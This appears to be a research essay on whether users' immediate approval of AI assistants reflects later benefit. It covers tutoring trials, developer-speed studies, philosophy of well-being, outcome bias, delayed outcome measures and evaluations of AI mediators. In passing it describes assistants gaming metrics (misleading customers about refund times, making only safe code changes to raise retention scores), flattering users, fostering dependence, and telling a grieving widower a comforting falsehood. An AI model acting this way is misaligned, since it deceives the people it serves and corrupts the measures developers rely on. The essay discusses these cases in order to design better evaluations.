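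During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, but in the test that followed, they scored 17% lower. Many had used the chatbot to get answers, which helps finish an exercise quickly but is a poor way to learn from it. Pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as pupils without AI in the test. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the test when they had not. The test came soon after the practice, so the gap between approval and benefit can appear as soon as the help is taken away.

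AI tutoring can also improve learning. In Nigeria, a World Bank team offered secondary pupils an after-school programme using Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, pupils given places by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final assessment than those who missed out. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the gain reflects the whole programme, including the teachers, and not just the chatbot. Together with the Turkish result, this suggests that how people use an assistant matters at least as much as whether they use one.

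METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap between impression and result among programmers. In its 2025 study, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

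That slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect programmers' speed. In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original study now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

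The finding about perception has held up better than the finding about speed. The participants were experts doing familiar work, and they had the finished product in front of them. They could use tests to check immediately that the code worked, but they couldn't see how long the work would have taken without AI. So even in programming, where immediate evidence is unusually good, they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

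### Where approval and benefit part

The evidence is strongest for personal dilemmas. Randomized evidence shows that people prefer an assistant that affirms them, but that within three weeks its users are slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. Feedback from Claude users is consistent with this, though it is subject to selection bias. For ordinary advice that is not deliberately flattering, users' approval seems to overstate the benefit without hiding any harm, at least on broad measures of well-being over a few weeks.

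The gap between users' approval and later outcomes is largest in learning. A pupil who finishes an exercise with a chatbot's help has good reason to be pleased with the answer, but can't tell how much less they have learned than if they had worked it out themselves. In programming, there was a wide gap in early 2025 between how fast people thought they worked with AI tools and how fast they actually worked, but nobody has yet shown how wide it is with current tools.

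Approval and later judgement agree best when people can check an answer soon after reading it. The steady accuracy ratings in the browser-extension study are modest evidence of this, although a person's second rating doesn't prove that the answer was right. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well, as participants in the UK trial did when asked whether they intended to follow the advice.

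For many of the decisions with the highest stakes, none of these studies measured both the user's approval and the later outcome. The UK trial included conversations about health and careers, but it measured how people felt, not whether an illness improved or a new job worked out. None of the studies followed people who had asked about debts, legal disputes or whether to have a child. None asked the partner, friend or sister affected by what the user did, whose account might differ most from the user's rating.

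## When a later judgement is better than an earlier one

According to premise 3, later evidence tracks benefit better than approval does. But researchers who follow up with AI users may record what people did, ask them to rate the help again, or ask how they are feeling. These kinds of later evidence can disagree, so premise 3 may hold for only some of them.

Ana, a nurse, asks an assistant whether to accept a better-paid post in a city where she knows nobody. It encourages her, and she goes. A year later, a researcher could check what happened, such as whether she still has the job and how often she sees her old friends. The researcher could also ask for a hindsight rating, which is her present opinion of the advice, or ask how her life is going without mentioning the assistant. These three measures can disagree, because Ana might have the salary she hoped for and think the advice was excellent,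 yet spend most evenings lonely.

### What would make the advice a benefit

Whether Ana is better off depends partly on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists hold that a good life is one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in their own right, not just because people enjoy or want them.

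A hedonist would want to know how Ana has felt over the whole year, so the best evidence would be her answers to regular questions about her mood. A desire theorist would look first at what happened. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) explains that, on the standard version of the theory, what a person wanted only has to occur, even if they feel no satisfaction. An objective list theorist would count the friendships Ana lost even if she doesn't miss them.

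A good hindsight rating is Ana's testimony about the benefit, and its value depends on what she knows and how fairly she judges. The rating is not itself a benefit on any of these accounts, apart from any pleasure she takes in thinking that she chose well.

A developer can often measure benefit without choosing between the theories, because they agree on most everyday goods such as friendship, which nearly everyone wants and enjoys. The theories diverge when someone is happy but deceived. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked best, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. He thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. An assistant that keeps its users happy with false beliefs raises the same question on a smaller scale.

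### Why hindsight can help

The simplest reason to trust a later judgement is that the person knows more. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have become allergic to cherries. To deal with such cases, many desire theorists look to what people would want if they had all the facts. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted among those facts a perfect forecast of how it would feel to get the thing they wanted. Nobody has such a forecast, but Ana knows more about how living in the new city feels after a year there than she did on the evening she asked.

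A later judgement may also depend less on the assistant's style. Someone who rates an answer at once has its confident prose in front of them, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite research suggesting that quick judgements rely on cues such as fluency. Waiting alone may not be enough, though, because a second rating adds little if the person has learned nothing since the first. Participants in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser-extension study attributed their changed ratings to checking and rethinking as well as to the passing of time.

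Finally, the person may have had an experience they could previously only imagine. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what it is like to become a parent before doing so (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Critics reply that people can learn a good deal beforehand by looking after a younger sibling or watching friends become parents. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what others say about the value of the experience, even if she could not imagine it herself. This answer to Paul also supports using hindsight, since such testimony is valuable only if those people have learned something from the experience.

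### Sound advice that ends badly

A person who knows how things turned out may blame the advice for bad luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both cases.

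The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias.

In another experiment, the researchers used gambles so that raters could not suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed but only 9.3 if it would have paid. A user might likewise rate good advice lower after learning that an option they had rejected would have done better.

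Outcome bias also affects whom people are willing to rely on. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student tried the unknown deck, lost, sensibly switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the student won with the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again. After the two losses, 12 people became less willing to let the student choose for them and three became more willing. After the two wins, one became less willing and 13 more willing, although the switch made less sense.

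The bias was larger in a replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each of the 692 participants read only one version of the bypass case. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 people thought the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. So most people who rate an assistant in hindsight would probably see no bias to correct.

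Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept using them when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and when a series of similar decisions reveals the true odds. Both conditions are common with AI assistants. Suppose sound advice works out for 80% of users and poor advice for 60%. If a developer compares one user of each, the poor advice does better 12% of the time and the two tie 56% of the time. With 100 users of each, the poor advice does better in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

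However, averaging works only when people's luck is independent. If an assistant tells a million people to buy shares and the market crashes, they all lose, and their average result is no fairer a measure of the advice than a single case.

Averaging also can't remove a bias that most raters share. In the gambling experiment, the gamble was worth $240 on average and the safe option $200. Yet when people's ratings are weighted by how often each result would occur, the gamble averages 4.7 and the safe option 10.5. Some of that gap may reflect a reasonable preference for certainty. But a developer relying on such ratings would favour cautious assistants, however many ratings it collected. Showing users the original conversation before asking for a rating might help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which people showed less outcome bias after thinking about the decision-maker's intentions.

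### People who would be glad either way

People can also judge a decision too favourably in hindsight. Someone who has moved city on an assistant's advice has a motive to conclude that the advice was right, because otherwise the move was an expensive mistake. Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions, but they mention earlier experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task.

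But a person can be glad about a poor choice without rationalising it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when people should choose something because they expect to be glad of it later. This reasoning is often good, for instance when someone chooses a job that leaves time for their family. It clearly fails if the gladness will come from misleading evidence, or from a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices.

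A harder case is a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and, reasonably, won't wish she had waited. If she waits, she will probably love a different child and be glad she waited. Harman argues that waiting would still be much better for her. Her later preference for having had the baby would be reasonable because of a love she doesn't yet have, so it gives her no reason to have the baby now.

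Ana may similarly be glad she moved because she met a partner in the new city. If the assistant had told her to stay, she might have been just as glad she stayed. Her rating would then be high whichever advice she received, so it could not show which advice was better. A researcher could instead ask what she would tell a friend who faces the same choice and hasn't met anyone there. This would reduce the effect of her attachment, but not of any wish to defend her decision.

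### When the assistant has changed the judge

An assistant that people consult every day for years can change the values by which they judge it. Heathwood describes related problems for desire theories of well-being. People who can't get what they want sometimes adapt by wanting less, and an advertiser might brainwash someone into wanting a silly gadget. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined offering people an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes them wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, people should accept, but Parfit believed few would. An assistant could earn excellent ratings for years by making people feel a need to consult it each morning and then meeting that need.

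One response would be to let the earlier self decide. Another of Parfit's characters, a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune, asks his wife to think of him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. But an earlier self can also be too ignorant to judge. An orphan brought up in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like.

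Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together, much as a group combines its members' preferences. Paul objects that this treats people's future selves as strangers. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of preferences between selves with very different values, so a developer could not yet rely on this calculation.

A more practical approach is to ask how the change came about. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, unlike passing preferences. They are concerned with judgements that are not authentic to the person's own values, and don't treat a change in behaviour, or a willing decision to defer to someone, as harmful in itself. A later rating can't show whether a judgement is authentic, so researchers also need to know what happened in the conversations.

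### Overriding what people want now

Even if later judgements were perfectly reliable, a critic could object that a developer has no right to overrule adults on behalf of their future selves. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval of troubling conversations could reflect a robust desire to defer to AI, not just a short-term preference.

But believing that something is good for people does not by itself entitle anyone to impose it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can have demanding standards for a good life and still oppose all interference in how others live. They can also think that running one's own life is part of what makes it good. A developer can therefore measure what happened to users without forcing anything on them, although the objection becomes more serious once the measurements change how the assistant behaves.

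The earlier and later selves also often want the same thing. The customers in the shopping experiments wanted a suitable product from the start, so hindsight training helped them get what they had asked for. Anderson and colleagues observe that even a smoker who enjoys a cigarette may already dislike the habit. The conflict is then partly between two things the smoker wants today.

The objection is strongest when someone wants agreement now, knows what they are asking for and may regret it later. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what it is asked, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. It would be fair to judge a coach largely by later results, and a concierge mainly by whether it did the job. The researchers also note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and make people use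 an assistant less, so paternalism may not produce the benefits its defenders expect.

Sometimes the whole benefit comes during the conversation. A person who wants a joke at a bus stop, or company at three in the morning after a funeral, may have everything they wanted by the time they close the app. A follow-up a month later would show no effect, which a careless developer might record as a failure. For comfort and entertainment, the immediate rating is the better measure because the person is reporting an experience rather than predicting one. Later evidence can still reveal harm, for example if the person who wanted company has stopped ringing their friends.

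### Four test cases

The first case is good advice followed by bad luck. Suppose Ana's new hospital closes four months after she arrives. The assistant had checked its finances, which looked healthy, and had warned her that any move carries some risk. She is out of work and miserable, and gives the advice one star. The later evidence shows that the move did not benefit her, but it is very weak evidence about the quality of the advice. An expert who read the original conversation without knowing about the closure would judge that better.

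The second is a comforting falsehood that nobody discovers. A widower pastes in his wife's medical notes and asks whether she would have lived if he had called an ambulance an hour sooner. The notes suggest that she probably would have. The assistant tells him it would have made no difference, and he believes this for the rest of his life. A hedonist would say the lie did him good. Desire theorists disagree about such cases. Heathwood gives the example of a person who never finds out about their spouse's affair. On the standard theory, the affair harms anyone who strongly wanted a faithful spouse, but it does not on a version that counts only what affects a person's experience. For the widower, the answer also depends on whether he wanted the truth or reassurance. Following up with him would never reveal the falsehood, because he would sincerely praise the assistant every time. Someone would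 have to compare the answer with the notes, and they could have done that on the first day.

In the third case, a man shows an assistant the novel he has been writing for six years, and it tells him that the plot falls apart halfway through. He resents this for a year, then rewrites the second half, finds a publisher and is grateful. A survey after six months would have counted honest help as a failure. But researchers can't keep waiting until people are grateful, because then no result would ever count against harsh advice, and some harsh advice is wrong. They should choose the date and the measure in advance. Here, it is better to measure whether the book improved than whether he has forgiven the assistant.

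The last case develops an example from Sharma and colleagues. A woman who cares about a local forest asks an assistant about a plan to clear it. Over several conversations she comes to believe that jobs should come first, and a year later she is glad the forest is gone. If she learned accurate facts about local unemployment and thought them over, she has changed her mind, but if the assistant pushed one side without her noticing, her approval is a product of that pressure. Her rating could be the same either way. Her earlier love of the forest doesn't show which happened, because people can have good reasons to revise their values. The best evidence would be the conversations and whether she keeps her new view after rereading them.

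### When to give the later judgement more weight

Harman discusses a principle on which people should prefer now what they expect to prefer reasonably later, provided that they won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what matters. Cases like that of the 14-year-old lead Harman to reject the principle, but its proviso is a useful starting point for judging AI help. A later judgement deserves more weight than an earlier one to the extent that it meets these conditions:

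- The person has learned something relevant by acting on the help or checking it. Users who adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations, so time alone is not enough.
- Luck has not decided the verdict, because the judge knows the original odds or because the developer is averaging over many people whose luck is independent.
- The person would have judged a worse choice less favourably, and would not have become attached to whatever they chose.
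- If the person's values have changed, they still accept the change once they know how it came about.
- The person was free to act and answer differently, unlike someone who keeps to a settlement out of fear.
- The help was meant to do some good after the conversation ended.

A hindsight rating often fails at least one of these conditions. Comparing a record of what happened with what the person said they wanted when they asked for help gives stronger evidence. Luck can still distort that comparison, but Ana can't change what she wrote a year ago to suit her life now.

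## Which delayed outcomes can be measured for AI assistants

To compare an outcome with what a user originally wanted, developers or researchers have to find out what happened. Premise 4 is that they can do this without too much effort or expense. The difficulty depends on the task. Anyone with access to the computer can inspect a program a month later, but a talk with an estranged sister leaves no record unless somebody asks about it.

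### Five tests for a measure

Suppose a phone company charges a customer twice, and the customer asks the company's assistant for a refund. The company counts the case as solved if the customer doesn't reopen it within 14 days. Help-desk software commonly records reopened cases, so this outcome is one of the easiest delayed outcomes to measure. Five tests help decide whether it is a good measure.

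- Closeness to benefit is how reliably a good result means that the person is better off. A customer who received the refund won't reopen the case, but neither will one who gave up.
- Delay is the time between the help and the result. Two weeks is short enough to compare two versions of an assistant while people still use them.
- Cost per case includes staff time, payments to participants and the effort spent on people who never reply. Here it is almost nothing.
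- Intrusion on privacy is how much someone else has to learn about the person. The phone company already holds the customer's account, so it learns very little.
- Ease of gaming is how far the score can rise without any benefit to the person. An assistant trained to keep cases closed could tell customers that refunds take 15 days.

Quick and cheap measures usually record what people do inside the product, which may have little to do with how their lives are going. The phone company could cheaply improve its measure by checking billing records for a sample of closed cases to see whether the refund arrived.

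### Code that stays in place

In programming, at least one company already uses a delayed outcome to compare versions of its product. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Merging is a sign of approval, though from experts. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which maintainers merged 83.8%. The paper notes that this high rate does not show whether the code's quality lasts over the following months.

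Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes a delayed measure, Keep Rate. For each set of changes its agent proposes, the company tracks what fraction is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It compares these rates between users who have different versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. A low rate suggests that users had to correct the agent's work or ask it to try again.

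Code can also survive only because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. And good code disappears when a company drops the feature it served.

It therefore helps to know why someone changed the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed more than 200,000 units of code in 201 open-source projects and found that the share of lines later modified was 15.8 percentage points lower for agents' code than for people's. This counts against the suspicion that agents write disposable code, which maintainers merge quickly and soon replace. But corrections made up 26.3% of the changes to agents' code and 23.0% of the changes to people's. A count of surviving lines would not have shown this small difference.

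Even the share of code that survives depends on how researchers count it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up, includes the phrase "measurement choices decide the verdict" in its full title. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, and within a month programmers re-indent 20 of them, move ten to another file and rewrite ten to fix a bug. Software that looks for identical lines in the same place would report 60% survival, while software that ignores spacing and follows moved lines would report 90%. A company that changed its tracking software between two versions of an agent could mistake the higher figure for an improvement in the agent.

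Keep Rate is also fairly easy to game. An agent trained to raise it could learn to propose only small, safe changes and leave the hard part of the job to the user.

### Learning, advice and well-being

In education, the natural measure is a test that pupils take without the assistant. In the Turkish school trial, such a test showed a loss of learning that the practice scores did not. The test is hard to game if a teacher sets questions that the developer never sees. But it is a good measure of benefit only for people who want to learn. A shop owner who needs one spreadsheet formula loses little by forgetting it, so a more useful measure would be whether the spreadsheet still gives the right totals a month later.

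Researchers can ask whether people followed an assistant's personal advice. If they did, that is evidence that the advice influenced them, but poor evidence that it helped. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people followed the advice, but the researchers detected no lasting gain in well-being. An assistant could also score well on this measure by recommending only what people were going to do anyway.

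Regret is a closer measure of benefit, and behaviour sometimes reveals it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, for example, customers could return what they had bought. Most personal decisions, such as resigning from a job, have no equivalent of a return, so researchers have to ask people whether they regret them, and hindsight can distort the answers.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) lists many well-being scales that psychologists have developed, some for satisfaction and pleasure and others for growth, meaning and purpose. Newer scales cover unhealthy attachment to chatbots and compulsive use. These scales suit people who use an assistant heavily for months, but they aren't sensitive enough to judge a single answer, since a good tip about a mortgage will barely change anyone's score. Questions about depression or loneliness are also far more intrusive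 than a request for a star rating.

For medical advice, it would be better to know whether someone's blood pressure fell, or whether a person who needed a doctor saw one in time. A clinic may have that information, but the AI company usually doesn't.

Return visits are the easiest outcome to measure, because any company can count them. One person opens the app every evening to practise Spanish and another to ask whether their boyfriend still loves them, but the two look the same in a usage log. Knowing why people came back makes the count more informative. The learner may have reached chapter nine, while the other person is asking the same question for the thirtieth time. A developer who rewarded return visits alone would reward dependence as readily as usefulness.

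The table gives rough ratings on the five tests. "Good" always counts in the measure's favour, so it means quick in the delay column, cheap in the cost column, unintrusive in the privacy column and hard to game in the last column.

| Measure | Closeness to benefit | Delay | Cost per case | Privacy | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support case not reopened | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
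| Code still in place after some weeks | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Test score without the assistant | Good, for people who want to learn | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Advice followed | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Advice regretted | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Well-being scale | Good, but insensitive to one answer | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Health outcome in a medical record | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
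| Return visits | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Poor |

The measures that closely reflect whether users benefited are all slow or expensive. A developer would therefore do best to use a cheap measure on every case and one of these on a small sample, and to stop trusting the cheap measure if their results begin to diverge.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is a scheduled survey. When a conversation ends, the assistant asks whether it may follow up, and the user writes a sentence about what they hope to achieve. The developer sets the follow-up date in advance based on the type of decision, perhaps two days for a difficult message and six months for a new job. In the follow-up, users reread their sentence and report what happened before they say what they think of the advice. If they judged the advice first, people who had called it excellent might describe the results to match. Each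 invitation costs the developer almost nothing, but many people will ignore it, and those who reply may not be typical.

A paid panel reduces that problem. Researchers recruit people beforehand, record their conversations with permission and question them at fixed intervals. The UK trial of personal advice kept nearly all its participants this way. A panel can also include people who have stopped using the assistant and would not see a message inside the app. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging the conversation, and that long schedules drive participants away.

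Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to ask at a more natural moment with BITE, a browser extension that waits for a sign that the person may have acted on an answer before asking. It works in five steps.

1. A language model sorts each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into one of nine topics, such as travel, job applications or relationships, or into "other".
2. If the topic is one of the nine, a pop-up asks for a first rating of the answer's usefulness, accuracy, relevance and so on. The user can ignore it.
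3. When the user opens a message in Gmail, the extension sorts it by topic in the same way and compares its words with those of earlier conversations on that topic.
4. If the match is close enough, a second pop-up shows the original question and answer. It asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate it differently.
5. The extension then asks permission to share the user's relevant browsing between the two events. Until the user agrees, the record of sites, page titles and times stays in their browser.

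The matching rule divides the number of distinct words that the two texts share by the number that appear in either, and requires a result above 0.5. Two texts with 150 distinct words each would have to share more than 100 of them. A booking confirmation with 80 distinct words could never match a conversation with 200, because even if the conversation contained every word of the email, the result would be only 80/200, or 0.4. The rule will probably miss many real consequences. A match also doesn't prove that the person did anything, so the researchers use the email only as a reason to ask.

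The method works much better for tasks that produce a confirmation email, such as booking a hotel, than for resolving a quarrel. It also missed conversations that participants had on their phones. Most participants were comfortable with the way the extension asked for consent, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

The eight participants each received $40 for the two weeks, or up to $100 with bonuses. The total was between $320 and $800, or about $4.50 to $11 for each of the 71 conversations they rated twice. Only 5.8% of the captured conversations were about travel. If travel made up the same share of the conversations rated twice, each second rating of a travel conversation cost roughly $80 to $190, not counting the researchers' time. A panel meant to capture rare but important decisions will need many participants or a long study period.

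### Google's agenda for longer studies

Two weeks is too short to detect harm that builds up slowly. In an August 2026 agenda, Mitchell and colleagues, a team led from Google, argue that language researchers should move from judging single answers to measuring how people change over months of use. They call for measures of those changes, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that account for both.

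One of their examples shows why dates matter. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but the same ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a more serious problem. The two records could contain a similar amount of text, so a system that ignores dates could treat them alike.

One proposal is to combine evidence from randomised trials, field studies and simulations. Randomised trials can isolate the effect of one behaviour, such as flattery, but typically last only weeks. Field studies capture ordinary use, but other events in people's lives also affect the outcomes, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations can explore dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them, but they become less realistic over longer simulated periods.

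Another option in the agenda is to replace questionnaires with a model that estimates people's psychological state from what they type. This would cost very little per case, but Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations and note that people who never mention a problem may still have it. The method also has its own privacy problem, since people can decline to answer a questionnaire about depression but may not notice a model assessing them.

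The agenda doesn't choose among the scales it lists, set a follow-up date or specify how large a change should worry a developer. It proposes stepping in when a user's behaviour crosses "critical thresholds" but doesn't set any. It also doesn't rank the outcomes, so if an assistant made people slightly more capable but slightly lonelier, its developer could not tell whether the assistant had improved. Because the agenda is about the risk of prolonged use, it gives little attention to whether individual pieces of advice, such as on a lease or a rash, turned out well.

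### What simulated users can replace

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a public benchmark that tests assistants on simulated people. Experts and existing benchmarks supply the behaviours to look for, including good ones such as recommending professional mental health support and bad ones such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. One model writes three situations for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user and brings the conversation to certain critical moments. A judge model then labels whether the behaviour occurred. With 809 behaviours, six scenarios for each and ten assistants, this produced 48,540 conversations.

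The assistants showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the bad behaviours in only 16.3% of tests. They often failed these tests by completing a student's analysis. Some failures took several turns to appear. One assistant offered a balanced way to think about a job offer but, when the user pressed for a definite answer, said to turn it down. In emotional conversations, the assistants almost always encouraged the user to keep talking, which is another reason to be wary of using return visits as a measure.

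In checks of the simulation, MIT Media Lab's experts considered 81.4% of sampled conversations realistic. An outside panel's majority verdict matched the judge model's in 83.3% of cases, although panel members often disagreed with each other. These checks help establish how an assistant behaved, but not whether its behaviour benefited anyone. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this, noting that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous.

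Simulated users can replace volunteers when a test would be dangerous for real people, such as teenagers in crisis, or when a developer wants to put two versions of an assistant under the same pressure on the same day. Once a trial has shown that pupils learn less when a chatbot hands over answers, researchers can also use simulated pupils to check cheaply whether next month's model still hands them over.

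A simulation can't show whether a message repaired a friendship, because the friend who replies is also a model. Its reply depends on what it learned about friends from its training data, and the real friend may respond very differently.

### What evaluations of AI mediators measure now

Mediation researchers have already developed questions to ask parties months after mediation, so an AI mediator would be a good candidate for a follow-up study. But recent evaluations of AI mediators focus on the session itself.

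*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentMediation, a system in which language models play the parties and the mediator in civil disputes. The study ran more than 14,000 sessions based on 330 real disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The simulated parties accepted or rejected the final solution and rated their satisfaction. A judge model read the transcript and rated how far the parties had reached consensus and how likely the dispute was to end in court.

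This last rating, called litigation risk, is a forecast of a delayed outcome rather than a measurement of one. The judge model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of legal experts (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts were also predicting. Neither set of ratings could be checked against actual lawsuits, because the parties were simulated.

A low forecast of litigation risk also doesn't guarantee a good resolution. The forecast risk was lowest, at 16.75 out of 100, when all the parties put the others' interests ahead of their own, but their satisfaction was only 53, compared with 61 when they worked together on a solution. Chen and colleagues interpret this as superficial agreement that may come at the expense of a lasting resolution. The forecast risk would probably also be low for a mother who signs a custody agreement out of fear.

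In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI system that prepares one party for a mediation, a step that mediators often skip. In their first study, 38 students imagined a dispute with flatmates over chores, noise and guests, and spent about ten minutes with either the AI or a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, their confidence in reaching an outcome that would suit everyone rose from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with the mediator. The students never went on to negotiate, so it is unknown whether their confidence was justified.

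The first version of the AI affirmed what users said in 36.6% of its messages, nearly twice the human rate. Its users came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who spoke to a human came to see them as less important, which suggests that the AI may have hardened its users' positions. New instructions reduced affirmation to 16.8%, but in the second study, with 22 students, trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A developer who judged the versions by users' trust might have kept the more flattering one. Bergen and Kraus recommend following people into real negotiations, which would help show which version prepares them better.

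In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with the human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI's messages but not significantly after the human's.

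The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. This difference is a good reason to follow up with the parties later, because in Maryland, parties whose mediators had offered more opinions were less satisfied months later, though not on the day of the mediation. Suggesting a trade-off isn't quite the same as giving an opinion, but if it had a similar delayed effect, an evaluation that ends with the session could not detect it.

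Hale and Gratch scored each deal by how well it matched the priorities the seller stated beforehand. When they asked sellers again after the dispute, the two sets of priorities correlated at only 0.58. So even a score based on what people wanted depends partly on when researchers ask them.

Other evaluations rely on observers. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025), participants compared messages by GPT with messages by untrained human mediators and thought GPT's were more likely to lead to a resolution. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) used a judge model to score interventions in online arguments from 1 to 10, and *SoCRATES* (2026) scored simulated disputes with automated measures. These scores can help a developer find clumsy mediators before people use them, but they can't show which settlements last.

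### A follow-up study for an AI mediator

Suppose a small claims court offers an AI text-chat mediator to people disputing a debt. To find out whether the mediated settlements last, researchers could collect the following.

| When | Source | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | Each party separately | What they most want, whether they can talk to the other side, whether they are afraid of them, a telephone number and consent to follow-up |
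| At exit | Each party separately | Satisfaction with the result and, as a separate question, with the mediator; whether the other person listened; whether the parties controlled the decisions; whether the mediator pressed them to agree; what could stop the terms from working |
| Six months later | Each party separately, by telephone | How much the debtor has paid and when, any changes to the terms and who wanted them, new trouble, fear, regret, and whether they can speak to each other civilly |
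| Twelve months later | The court file | Requests for enforcement, new cases between the same people, appeals and agreed changes, each counted separately |

The questions about listening, control and pressure measure procedural justice, and some were linked to later results in the mediation studies. At six months, interviewers should ask about payments before opinions, and should work for the court or a university so that nobody feels obliged to be polite about the company's product. They need to reach both the debtor and the creditor, who may give different accounts that a bank record can often resolve.

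The researchers should also telephone people who reached no agreement. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), and many judged success more by communication than by agreement. One said mediation succeeded if the parties could return to a pleasant or neutral relationship. Another described coworkers who aired their grievances, went back to work without a written agreement and let the matter go. The relationship matters less when the parties are strangers arguing over a car repair.

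An empty court file, changed terms and full payment can each be misleading on their own, so no single score can sensibly combine them. The researchers should read them together with the interviews and, if a party was afraid, examine what happened in the session before counting the case as a success.

An AI mediator's behavior is easier to study than a human's because a text chat leaves a complete transcript, whereas the Maryland researchers had to train observers and send them into the room. Researchers could check, for example, whether the AI asked if the terms were realistic. A human mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed does this by asking, "Could you actually pay this?" Researchers could then compare how often debtors paid when the AI had asked a similar question and when it had not. Mediation is confidential, so the parties would have to agree to this use of the transcript,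 and the court would have to decide whether the AI company may see it.

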